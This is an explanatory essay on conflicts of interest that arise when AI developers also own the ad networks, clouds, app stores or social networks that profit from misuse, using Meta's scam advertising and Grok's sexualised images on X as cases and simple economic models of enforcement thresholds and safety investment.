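# Conflicts of interest when AI developers profit from misuse

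## How AI developers can earn money from misuse

Several of the largest AI developers also own advertising systems, social networks, cloud services or app stores that earn money when other people use AI. Some of that use is misuse, meaning that it breaks the law or the company's own rules and harms somebody. The company then has to police conduct that brings it revenue. Around the turn of 2026, for example, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot built into the site, to turn photographs of real women into sexualised images. xAI, which had developed Grok and also owned X, sold subscriptions to both and advertising on X.

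### What a conflict of interest is

The usual account of a conflict of interest comes from professional ethics. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2009) defines it as a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the activity, such as a patient's welfare or the quality of research. The secondary interest is typically money, though Thompson also counts career advancement and favours to friends. He considers most secondary interests legitimate and objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on financial gain because regulators can measure it, not because it corrupts more than ambition does.

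For an AI company, the primary interest is the safety of users and of the people they might harm, and the secondary interest is revenue. The judgment at risk is often how sure the company must be that an account is abusive before blocking it, since it rarely knows for certain. This required level of certainty is called the enforcement threshold, and a company can raise or lower it without changing its published rules.

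Thompson was writing about medicine, and the concept does not automatically apply to companies. Doctors owe a duty to their patients, while the managers of an advertising platform answer to shareholders, and some of those managers might say that revenue is the purpose of the business. Thompson concedes that people may dispute what an institution's primary interest is. But AI companies publish rules against misuse and tell the public that they enforce them, so they have publicly stated the purpose of this one activity. According to *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, most scholarship applies the concept to any person or organization whose decision-making role might allow an improper benefit. A committee of the US National Academies, drawing on Thompson's earlier work, adopted a definition that covers actions as well as judgment.

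Thompson states that a conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone. He argues against investigating motives case by case because the inquiry would be intrusive and would usually fail, since most decisions involve several considerations and even the people deciding may not know which one influenced them most. If money has distorted a judgment, Thompson treats that as a different kind of offence, which may involve negligence or dishonesty. A critic can therefore show that a company has a conflict of interest by showing what it owns and how it earns money, but needs evidence about particular decisions to show that the conflict changed the company's behaviour.

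In *Commentary On Taking a Position of Influence*, the philosopher Michael Davis considers an engineer whom a university asks to sit on a committee that awards research money, at a time when she wants to apply for some of it. She could fail at the job because she lacks competence, or because she lacks independence, meaning that some pressure or loyalty makes her less likely to do the job as a competent colleague would. Outsiders may find the two failures hard to tell apart. A platform that leaves a fraudulent advertisement running may have poor detection software, or it may have good software and a reason not to act on the results. Davis also notes that the engineer may "bend over backward to be fair" and become biased in favor of her rivals. A company that fears being accused of profiteering could likewise become too strict on its own channel.

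Davis would let the engineer accept a minor conflict if avoiding it is too burdensome, provided that her employer gives informed consent and the arrangement does not damage the profession's reputation. Informed consent is hard to get on a social network, because people who lose money to a scam or find fake nudes of themselves online never agreed that the platform should be the judge, and they mostly cannot see how it judges.

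Conflicts also differ in severity. Thompson estimates the likelihood of undue influence from the size of the secondary interest relative to ordinary income or budgets, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the decision-maker's discretion. He estimates how much harm could follow from the value of the primary interest, how widely the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent can review the decision. Owning a revenue source is about as close and lasting as a financial relationship gets. The relative size of the revenue varies a great deal, depending on where in the business the money arrives.

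### Where the money comes in

A revenue layer is any part of a company through which a use of AI earns money. The most direct one is the model itself. Developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text that in English averages a little less than a word, with separate prices for input and output. The more messages a fraudster generates this way, the more the developer earns. Consumer chatbots mostly run on monthly subscriptions, which give developers a weaker incentive to tolerate misuse, because the subscriber has already paid and every further image uses computing power. Developers can usually inspect prompts and outputs unless a contract with a business customer rules it out. They generally cannot see what happens afterwards, such as whether anyone sent the message or lost money over it. When a developer publishes its model for anyone to download and run, it earns no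 fee from that use and cannot see the prompts or outputs.

Cloud companies rent out computers and charge for each hour of processor use, each gigabyte stored and, if the cloud also hosts a model, each token. At a hypothetical price of $3 per processor per hour, a customer who rents ten processors for a hundred hours owes $3,000, whatever the processors produce. The cloud company knows who pays and how much computing they use, but it usually promises business customers not to look at their content.

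App stores earn a commission on what customers pay inside apps. Apple and Google, which run the two big phone app stores, long took a standard 30 percent, or 15 percent from smaller developers, though courts and regulators have since pushed those rates down in some markets. At 30 percent, a store earns $3 from a $10 subscription to a nudify service, an app or website that uses AI to make fake nude images of real people. The store reviews the app before listing it and can see its description, customer reviews and sales figures, but not the images that users make with it. A free app funded by advertising pays no commission, but the store's owner may still profit if it also runs the network that supplies the ads, as Google does.

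A social network earns money mainly by selling advertisements next to what people post, and increasingly from subscriptions. It can see the posts, the accounts behind them and the complaints from other users. Its advertising records are more valuable because they show who is paying to reach whom. Facebook's *Bidding*, a guide for advertisers, lists the events they can choose to pay for: impressions (single showings of an ad), clicks or various other actions. An advertiser who pays for impressions or clicks owes the money before anybody knows whether the advertised goods exist.

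Advertisers buy these places through a new auction each time. According to Google's *The ad auction*, Google's system finds every ad whose keywords match a search, then drops ineligible ones, including any that Google has disapproved. It ranks the rest by a score called Ad Rank, which combines the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the page it links to, and other factors. Each advertiser pays only what is needed to beat the advertiser ranked below it or to clear a minimum score.

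Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example with five advertisers, whose Ad Ranks are 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. An ad needs an Ad Rank of at least 40 to appear above the search results and at least 8 to appear below them. The advertisers at 80 and 50 appear above the results. The one at 80 pays just enough to beat 50, and the one at 50 pays just enough to meet the minimum of 40. The advertisers at 30 and 10 appear below the results. The one at 30 pays just enough to beat 10, and the one at 10 pays just enough to meet the minimum of 8. The advertiser at 5 does not appear.

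Suppose the advertiser with an Ad Rank of 50 is a fraudster, and that all the ads are of equal quality and get one click each, so that an Ad Rank can be treated as a bid in cents. Google collects about 50, 40, 10 and 8 cents, or $1.08 in total. If it blocks the fraudster, the advertiser at 80 has no competitor above the results and pays only the minimum of 40 cents, so the total falls to 58 cents. Google loses the fraudster's 40 cents and another 10 cents from an honest advertiser whose price the fraudster's bid had raised.

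The loss can also be trivial. If three advertisers bid 80, 78 and 76 cents for a single position, blocking the top bidder costs Google 2 cents, because the next bidder takes the place and pays 76 cents where the first had paid 78. How much a platform loses by blocking fraud therefore depends on how many honest advertisers are bidding for the same position, which presumably differs a lot between countries and products. This calculation also leaves out long-term effects, since people who have lost money to a scam may stop clicking on ads.

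### Who owns what in late 2026

A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of a supply chain, such as an AI model and the channel that sells or spreads the model's output. The main AI developers differ widely in how vertically integrated they are.

| Company | Model | Cloud, computing or app store | Social network or advertising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini | Google Cloud; Google Play | YouTube; ads on search, video and other companies' sites |
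| Meta | The models behind its Meta AI assistant | App store for its virtual-reality headsets | Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp; ads on them |
| Microsoft | Its own MAI models, and OpenAI's under licence | Azure; Microsoft Store | LinkedIn; ads on Bing and elsewhere |
| Amazon | Nova | Amazon Web Services; Amazon Appstore | Twitch; ads in its shop and on its video services |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Grok | Data centres that it leases to other developers | X; ads on X |
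| OpenAI | GPT | Directory of outside apps inside ChatGPT | Ads in ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Claude | None of note; rents computing from others | None |

Shareholdings make it even harder to tell who profits from misuse. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon hold stakes in Anthropic. All three also sell other developers' models through their cloud services.

SpaceX assembled its collection of businesses the fastest. X became part of xAI in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Social Media Today's report on SpaceX's filing to sell shares to the public. In July, xAI was renamed SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). According to the filing, X had about 550 million monthly users and Grok had about 117 million. About 6.3 million people paid for a subscription, 4.4 million of them for premium versions of X and the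 rest for Grok. X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, less than half its 2022 total. SpaceX also told investors that it did not currently sell advertising on the Grok API, which other companies' software uses to access the model.

Most of the company's AI revenue no longer comes from advertising. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with computing leases, Grok and the newly acquired coding tool Cursor all contributing. At its 2025 pace, X's advertising would bring in about $450 million a quarter, or about 6 percent of that sum. According to the share filing, Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use xAI's data centres, or $3.75 billion a quarter if it pays evenly. By Thompson's test of relative size, SpaceX would seem to have less to lose from cleaning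 up the advertising on X than a company that depends on advertising, and more to lose from offending a big computing customer. SpaceX's holdings may change again, as its *Form 10-Q* (2026) mentions an evaluation of a possible combination with the carmaker Tesla.

### Three kinds of case

A company that owns every layer in the table may still have only an ordinary commercial stake in a given piece of misuse. Its stake depends on whether its own model made the material and whether its own channel earned money from it.

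When one company owns both a chatbot and the social network where its output spreads, it can earn money from misuse through both. Grok's sexualised images on X are the clearest example. If the company tightens the rules, it risks making the chatbot less attractive to subscribers and the social network less busy, and the same management weighs both losses.

In a channel-only case, the company earns money from harmful material that its own model did not make, or is not known to have made. Meta's revenue from scam advertisements is an example, since nobody has shown that the scammers made the ads with Meta's AI. This is a real conflict of interest, but Meta would have it even if it had never trained a model, and a newspaper that sells ads to scammers has it too.

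People may also misuse a developer's model on another company's channel. In August 2025 Meta and OpenAI announced that they had disrupted a scam centre in Cambodia whose workers used ChatGPT to write opening messages that led their targets to chats on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. OpenAI could lose some fees by banning the scammers, but it had no stake in the traffic on WhatsApp. Each company also saw only part of the operation, since OpenAI could see the messages being written and Meta could see the accounts that received the replies.

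The full conflict arises only when the same company earns money from both the model and the channel, because enforcing its rules then reduces both sources of income. Much of the best evidence concerns scam advertising, where the company earns money from the channel but not from the model. This evidence can show how a company behaves when enforcement reduces its revenue, but it cannot show by itself that owning an AI model makes enforcement worse.

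People who agree on all of this still disagree about how ownership affects enforcement. Some argue that a company that owns the source of the revenue will enforce its rules less strictly, because every block costs it money. Others expect it to enforce them better, because it sees more of the abuse and suffers more when users and advertisers lose trust. Thompson allows for something similar in medicine, where the inventor of a treatment may have to help design the trial for the results to be valid. Still others think ownership matters much less than platform liability, a legal duty on the platform to pay for harm done by its users.

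Much of this disagreement is about facts. Have managers held back enforcement to protect revenue? Do companies that own both the model and the channel find abuse sooner than companies that own only one, and do they act on what they find? Does a developer with no advertising business handle the same abuse better? When a law or a court makes misuse more expensive for a company whose holdings stay the same, does its enforcement change?

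## The argument that owning the revenue source weakens enforcement

The worry that a company will police its own customers badly resembles an older concern in competition law. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) examines companies that run a marketplace and also sell in it. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US antitrust and consumer-protection agency, argues that Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook set the rules for millions of dependent businesses and so "function as regulators", a phrase she takes from a report for the European Commission. They also compete with some of those businesses. Apple, for instance, decides which music apps may enter its App Store while it sells Apple Music. Khan proposes structural separation, a rule that forbids a company from owning two stages of a supply chain.

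Khan draws the reasoning from older American rules. Lawmakers tried to keep railroads from hauling coal they had mined themselves, because those railroads had a reason to give other mine owners worse service. They kept banks out of other industries partly for fear of biased lending. In Khan's example, a bank that owned a copper business might refuse credit to rival copper companies. She writes that whether the bank actually did so was secondary, since "the incentive and ability are deemed a sufficient threat". Thompson also holds that a conflict exists before anybody acts on it, but the lawmakers Khan describes went further and banned the arrangement. Khan accepts that separation has costs, including lost efficiencies and less investment by platforms, and that few cases may warrant it.

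Khan, writing about competition, described platforms that treat rivals too harshly, while critics of Meta accuse it of treating paying fraudsters too gently. In both cases, one company makes the rules and has a financial stake in how it applies them, and the direction of the bias depends on whom the rules would affect. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) finds the same conflict among AI developers that sell access to their models and also build apps. In April 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a start-up whose coding app ran on Anthropic's models, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic was building up its own coding tool at the time. A developer can evidently act fast against a customer when doing so serves its commercial interest.

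US senators have applied this argument directly to misuse. In November 2025 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate Meta over scam advertising. They accused Meta of "conscious choices based on business considerations" that let it profit from illicit ads (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2025). Their letter is not independent evidence, because they relied mainly on Reuters' descriptions of internal Meta documents, in articles now collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. They asked for penalties only "if the reporting is accurate". A year later another group of senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about ads for nudify services. They said that Meta bans these ads but "continues to profit" from them (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). Nudify services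 are a misuse of AI, but the senators object to Meta's advertising business and do not allege that its models made the images.

Some former employees agree with the senators. Rob Leathern, who ran business integrity at Facebook until 2020, told Reuters that the share of abusive ads among those Meta sold in China was "not defensible". He told Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, that Meta could lower that share by measuring how often each partner agency's ads broke the rules and dropping the worst agencies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report in which current and former staff said Meta was reluctant to put obstacles in front of ad buyers.

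Put together, their case runs as follows:

1. Misuse brings in revenue.
2. The company that receives the revenue also decides what to block.
3. Outsiders cannot see how it decides.
4. The company will therefore block too little.

### Deriving the enforcement threshold

A small model shows how revenue affects the enforcement threshold. Suppose a company earns R from an account, whether the account is honest or fraudulent. If the account is fraudulent, the company also bears a cost L, which might include fines, refunds, complaints and users who leave. The company's software estimates the probability of fraud as p. If the company leaves the account alone, it can expect R − pL. If it blocks the account, it gets nothing. A company that cares only about money therefore blocks when

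pL > R, or p > R/L.

Suppose a company earns R = 95 from each account, loses L = 100 on each fraudulent one, and blocks an account only when the expected loss exceeds the revenue. It then blocks an account only when it is more than 95 percent sure the account is fraudulent. If a hundred accounts each have a 60 percent chance of being fraudulent, the company earns 9,500 from them and expects to lose 6,000, so it keeps them all and expects to come out 3,500 ahead. If L is less than R, the company never blocks an account, even when it is certain the account is fraudulent.

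Now suppose that the company must forfeit whatever fraudsters pay it. It then keeps R only if the account is honest, and it blocks when

pL > (1 − p)R, or p > R/(R + L).

With the same numbers, the threshold drops to 95/195, or about 49 percent. The hundred suspicious accounts now bring in 3,800, all from the forty honest customers, and still cost 6,000, so the company blocks them all. Its software and customers are the same as before, and its decision changes only because it no longer keeps the fraudsters' money.

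These numbers are illustrative. They produce the same 95 percent certainty threshold that Meta reportedly requires before banning advertisers, but nobody has shown that Meta arrived at its rule this way. A company might also set a high threshold to avoid blocking honest customers.

Blumenthal and Hawley asked the agencies to make Meta give up all its profits from fraudulent ads, which is close to the forfeiture case. In practice, regulators would catch only some of the fraud. If the company expects to forfeit the money from one fraudster in ten, the threshold becomes R/(L + 0.1R), or about 87 percent, which is much nearer to 95 percent than to 49. Forfeiture also does little by itself, because if L is zero, a company that hands back every fraudster's payment loses nothing by keeping the account and has no reason to look for fraud.

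A penalty bid charges a higher price in an ad auction to an advertiser who is suspected of fraud but not blocked, so it changes R for exactly the accounts in doubt. The senators call Meta's version a "scam tax". If Meta's earnings from a suspect rose from 95 to 100 as a result, blocking would never be profitable. But an advertiser who faces higher prices also wins fewer auctions, so R may fall instead. Meta says its tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

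### How the conflict can work without bad intent

The model has one decision-maker who compares revenue with fraud. In a large company, it is possible that nobody makes this comparison. Managers can still produce the same result through budgets and job descriptions, and the documents on the Pulitzer Prizes page contain examples of most ways this can happen.

A company can weaken enforcement most directly by limiting how much revenue its safety team may cost it. Meta reportedly did this in early 2025, although it says the figure was a projection and not a hard limit. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers counts toward such a limit, as does revenue lost by blocking fraudsters. A team afraid of reaching the limit will pursue the surest cases and leave the rest, so some scammers stay on the platform without anyone having to choose which ones. A softer version is to have safety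 staff consult the sales side. Before closing some accounts that mostly ran banned ads, Meta's safety staff wanted to confirm that the colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object, "given the revenue impact".

A company can also define violations narrowly. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke its rules. The others, in the words of an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent big technology companies. There is an innocent reason for narrow rules, which is that reviewers can apply them consistently. But widening them takes work and costs revenue, so it is easy to put off.

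Companies often understaff enforcement after treating a problem as minor. In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, a matter of bad user experience. It later laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and it told safety staff to limit their use of its computers because virtual reality and AI needed so much of the company's resources. Meta says that it has since greatly expanded the staff working on scam ads. The computing limit connects AI development to enforcement in a way that doesn't depend on revenue from misuse, because training a model and detecting scams can require the same processors, and a company may give training priority. In February 2026 the Office of Representative Amo (2026) published a letter asking Meta about scam prevention, including how many workers it employs.

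Slow review has much the same effect as a high threshold. Meta usually removes suspicious ads automatically, but it left flagged ads from its biggest Chinese agencies running until a person had checked them, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this system "mistake prevention", and it may well have prevented some mistakes. According to an internal document, the delay also gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Meta earned money from the ads while they awaited review.

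A product feature can help fraudsters even if nobody intends it to. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, bought test ads that promised a return of 10 percent a week. Meta's AI tool generated ten new versions for him, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined them. A tool that makes ads more enticing will do the same for scams unless somebody builds in a check. One reporter's test cannot show how often real scammers accept such suggestions, so Meta's scam advertising remains a channel-only case.

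### Does misuse pay?

A company that sells ads clearly earns gross revenue from misuse, although when it blocks a fraudster, the next bidder may replace most of the lost revenue. The premise that the company profits from misuse is weaker for chatbots sold by monthly subscription, and weaker still for a developer with few abusive customers and many large ones who care about its reputation.

Misuse may also cost the company more than it brings in, by driving users away. Economists argue more generally that a platform is worth more to its users when the products on it are good, and that the owner can turn that value into profit, so the owner should be a "good steward". Khan answers this objection in an appendix. Meta similarly says in its defence that it fights scams because neither its users nor its legitimate advertisers want them. Leathern partly agrees, and told Lazarus that when people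 stop trusting ads, the ads work less well for every advertiser.

Khan replies that the theory has many exceptions, and three seem to apply to scams. A platform funded by advertising can gain from conduct that makes the service worse for users if the extra advertising revenue exceeds the loss. Users may not know whom to blame, as when a Spotify customer blames Spotify for a problem that Apple caused. And leaving is hard when a person's friends or records are on the platform. Other companies may also bear part of the loss of trust. If scams make people suspicious of all online ads, a company that sells a fifth of them might suffer only about a fifth of the damage.

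Meta's priorities suggest that reputation does motivate enforcement, but only for some kinds of misuse. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands. According to a document in the Reuters series on the Pulitzer Prizes page, those scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, which threatened engagement and revenue. Somebody who lost savings to an unknown crypto trader had less power to hurt Meta. The objection therefore holds when the company needs to keep the victims happy, and is much weaker otherwise.

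### Who decides, and who can check?

The second premise is hardly in dispute, because a platform makes the first decision about what to block on its own service. The usual reply to the argument is that every business has a profit motive. Restaurants could save money on hygiene, and nobody calls that a special conflict of interest. But a diner who falls ill is the restaurant's own customer, and public inspectors can check the kitchen. An advertising platform's customers are the advertisers, while the victims are usually other people, and the platform's own employees do the inspecting. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, told Reuters that regulators would not let a bank profit from fraud and should not let a technology company do so either.

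Any company that sells ads has the same conflict of interest, which limits what the argument can prove about AI companies. Google and Meta both earn much of their money from ads, yet an internal Meta review in 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google's. Companies with the same profit motive can evidently behave quite differently.

The remedy also depends on where the conflict lies. If a court split Meta's AI business from Facebook, Facebook would still collect the advertising revenue and judge the advertisers. Only a rule that moved the judging from the seller, perhaps to an outside body, would remove the conflict over scam ads. Separation would do more where one company owns both the model and the network, as with Grok and X, because the chatbot's managers would no longer have a stake in the network's traffic. Khan doubts that walls between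 divisions of one company would be enough, since regulators have struggled to monitor them. To address the competition problem among AI developers, Brookings, which discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, rejects a ban on integration and prefers a rule against unreasonable discrimination between customers.

Outsiders can see many of Meta's ads in its public, searchable library, where researchers and police regularly find scams. But when Meta decides whether to act against an advertiser, they cannot see the likelihood of fraud its software assigned, the threshold Meta applied or how much money was at stake. After the Reuters report, Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* noted that no platform publicly reports how common scams are on its service, so it compared removals instead. Google took down 415 million scam ads in 2024, and Meta took down 134 million pieces of scam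 ad content in most of 2025. A company can remove more because it has better detection or because it has more fraud, so these totals reveal little about how well either company polices scams. Leathern told Indicator that "we don't have objective ways of knowing" how bad the problem has become. He and Rob Goldman, a former head of Meta's ads business, founded CollectiveMetrics.org, a nonprofit that aims to make digital advertising more transparent.

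A company can also influence what outsiders find. Meta's staff repeated the searches they expected regulators and journalists to make in the ad library and deleted the scams that came up, with the stated aim of making them "not findable". Abraham called this "regulatory theater". Meta answers that it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, which does benefit users. The deletions still make the library a poor sample, because the ads that nobody was expected to search for stayed up.

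Regulators with legal powers can see more, but they work slowly, and a scam campaign can be over in days. The European Commission opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024. According to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, it announced a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. Meta may still respond before a final decision.

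### How much blocking would be enough?

Critics who say a company blocks too few accounts need some idea of how many it should block. Blocking every suspected account would go too far. If a company blocks a thousand accounts that each have a 60 percent chance of being fraudulent, it shuts out about four hundred honest customers, some of whom may depend on the platform for their income.

The model can include the further cost to the company of blocking an honest customer, such as appeals and lost future business. If that cost is C, the threshold becomes (R + C)/(L + C). With C = 100, it rises from 95 to 97.5 percent, and in the forfeiture case from 49 to 66 percent. A company that kept none of the fraudsters' money would still demand 95 percent certainty if losing an honest customer cost it nineteen times as much as keeping a fraudster. A high threshold is therefore weak evidence of a bad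 motive unless the critic knows how much the company expected to lose by blocking honest customers and how much by blocking fraudsters.

The risk of punishing honest firms does not explain everything in Meta's documents. Some big spenders could reportedly collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts, while a small advertiser could lose its account after as few as eight strikes for financial fraud. Part of this difference could be innocent, because an advertiser that runs more ads will collect more mistaken strikes. But in 2025 an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese partners whose accounts were running banned ads. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high", and did not mention the risk to honest firms.

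Instead of banning a suspicious account, a company can pause it and ask for identity documents, which harms an honest advertiser far less than a ban. Suppose that this check costs the company 1 and always identifies fraudsters. With R = 95 and L = 100, a company that keeps fraudsters' money gains only 5 by discovering one, so the check is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is above 20 percent. If the company forfeits that money, it gains 100 by discovering a fraudster, and the check is worthwhile above 1 percent. A revenue interest can therefore discourage a company from investigating as well as from blocking. Concern for honest customers doesn't justify skipping the check, because the check protects them from being banned by mistake.

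These formulas omit victims' losses unless a court, a regulator or departing users pass them on to the company. Blumenthal and Hawley put those losses at more than $50 billion a year in the United States. They multiplied an FTC estimate of total fraud, $158.3 billion, by the one-third of successful American scams in which Meta's staff thought its platforms were involved. The result is very rough because they assumed that these scams cost as much as others and held Meta responsible for all of the damage, although many scammers use free accounts and buy no ads. Even a tenth of the figure would be $5 billion, five times the maximum Meta reportedly expected to pay in penalties.

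## The argument that owning both the model and the platform strengthens enforcement

Some people expect a company that owns both an AI model and a social network to block more fraudsters, because it can identify them more accurately and loses more money from abuse. It can compare what customers ask the model for with what they then post, and it stands to lose money in both businesses if abuse drives away users or advertisers.

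### What one owner can see and do

The Cambodian scam centre, where OpenAI and Meta each saw only part of the operation, shows why the combined information might matter. Suppose one account in a hundred is fraudulent, and each company has a warning sign that is 20 times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. An account that triggers one warning has about a 17 percent chance of being fraudulent, so a company that banned every such account would ban about five honest customers for every fraudster. If an account triggers both warnings, and the two are independent, the chance is about 80 percent. A single owner would see both warnings and could act on them. The extra information only helps if the company is willing to use it, though, and a company that required 95 percent certainty would still do nothing.

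A company that owns both the model and the platform also has more ways to intervene. It can refuse to generate an image, block the image when somebody uploads it, show it to fewer people or close the customer's accounts on both services. Separate companies can cooperate too, as Meta and OpenAI did, but they have to agree on what to share, and rivalry or privacy law may make that harder.

Owning a model may give a network a new reason to remove junk. SpaceX told investors that Grok benefits from access to the roughly 350 million posts people write on X each day. Social Media Today suggests that this is partly why X is so keen to remove spam. The incentive seems much weaker for sexualised images, which don't obviously make the chatbot's answers worse.

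### Why two separate companies may do too little

When a developer makes its model safer, much of the benefit goes to the businesses that use the model, and they may not pay the developer for all of that benefit. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses one developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes makes harmful mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice, and the agencies bear the cost. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency separately over a fee. The agencies can then add their own safety training.

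The developer has some reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. But if bargaining gives it only half of the gain, it invests as if safety were worth half as much, which can reduce its effort by more than half. For example, suppose the agencies pay flat subscription fees and still do some training themselves, and the value of the developer's safety data grows with the square root of the amount. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profits. The agencies would gain collectively by paying it to collect more, but each bargains alone.

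By contrast, competition pushes all the agencies to do more safety work than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals.

A developer that owned one of the agencies would keep all of the benefit to that agency but only part of the benefit to the others. By this reasoning, common ownership should help most when a model mainly serves its owner's apps, and least when the developer sells to thousands of outside businesses. Tsoy does not analyse mergers, and focuses on everyday errors that the firms want to avoid. Misuse can be different, because a customer may be paying for the output that harms somebody else.

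In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a simpler game with one developer and one specialist, a firm that adapts the model for a particular use. The developer first adds an amount of safety, a. The specialist then adds a further amount, b, but cannot remove what the developer added. The two companies share revenue, which is proportional to total safety, a + b. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

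Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, the companies split the revenue equally, and both cost parameters are 1. The developer earns (a + b)/2 − a², and the specialist earns (a + b)/2 − b². Another unit of safety earns each company 1/2, at a marginal cost of 2a for the developer and 2b for the specialist, so each stops at 1/4 and total safety is 0.5.

Suppose that a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, just below the 0.5 that the two companies already achieve. The developer can then stop investing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and the product becomes slightly less safe. If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so such a rule can reduce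 safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind reduces safety.

Rules for both companies work much better in this game. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. The companies could not achieve this with a promise alone, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would profit by doing less than it had promised.

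Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' analysis to their simple cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The effect may therefore be uncommon in practice. But in both analyses the developer can invest too little because someone else receives part of the benefit, and having one company own both the model and the platform is one way to address that.

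### One owner against two when misuse pays

The following extension of Laufer and colleagues' game adds mergers and revenue from misuse, which they do not consider. The specialist is now a platform that earns m for each unit by which total safety falls short of 1. The two companies lose 1 in ordinary revenue for each unit of safety they forgo, so m = 0.6 means that revenue from misuse replaces 60 cents of every dollar lost.

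If the companies are separate, the developer gets nothing from misuse and still adds 1/4. The platform gains 1/2 in ordinary revenue from another unit of safety but loses m, so it chooses b such that

2b = 1/2 − m, or b = 1/4 − m/2.

Total safety is (1 − m)/2 until m reaches 1/2. Above that, the platform adds nothing, so total safety stays at 1/4.

A single owner receives all of the ordinary revenue and all of the misuse revenue. Another unit of safety is worth 1 − m to it, whether it adds that unit to the model or to the platform, so it sets

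2a = 1 − m and 2b = 1 − m.

Total safety is 1 − m, and it reaches zero when m = 1.

| Misuse revenue (m) | Separate developer adds | Separate platform adds | Total, two owners | Total, one owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two arrangements are equally safe when 1 − m = 1/4, or m = 0.75. Common ownership is safer below that point because the owner takes account of benefits that separate companies ignore. Above it, common ownership is less safe because the income from misuse discourages safety work on the model as well as on the platform, whereas an independent developer has no share in that income and still adds its 0.25.

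These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and the crossover point moves when the assumptions change. If the developer received 80 percent of the ordinary revenue, it would add 0.4 on its own, and common ownership would stop helping at m = 0.6. The crossover disappears if the platform can remove the developer's safeguards at the same cost as adding new ones. At m = 0.8, a separate platform would then remove 0.15 of the developer's 0.25 and leave 0.10, compared with 0.20 under one owner. An independent developer is therefore a safeguard only if the platform can't undo its work, and a platform realistically could do so with models that anyone can download and modify.

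Legal liability, which the economists Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier have modelled, could reduce m by making the platform pay for harm. The comparison also covers only material that the developer's model makes. If scammers write their ads without the platform's AI, safety work on that AI does not stop them, and the platform faces the same choice whether or not it owns a model.

### Do advertisers make platforms stricter?

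The rest of the case for common ownership depends on how users and advertisers react to abuse. Advertisers care about brand safety, which means keeping their ads away from harmful content. In *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, Madio and Quinn (2024) analyze how this affects a free, ad-funded network where some posts are unsafe for brands but not clearly illegal. Removing those posts has a brand-safety effect, which attracts advertisers, and an audience effect, which depends on users' tastes. The audience grows if users dislike the posts, which benefits advertisers a second time, but it shrinks if users enjoy them, leaving advertisers with fewer people to reach.

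The network removes no unsafe posts if users enjoy them enough and advertisers do not mind them much. In the version of the theory that Madio and Quinn solve completely, this happens when λ ≤ rφ, where λ is an advertiser's loss from unsafe posts, r is what the advertiser earns per user reached, and φ is how much users enjoy the posts. They mention the blogging site Tumblr, which lost nearly 30 percent of its traffic after it banned pornography in late 2018 to make itself safer for brands.

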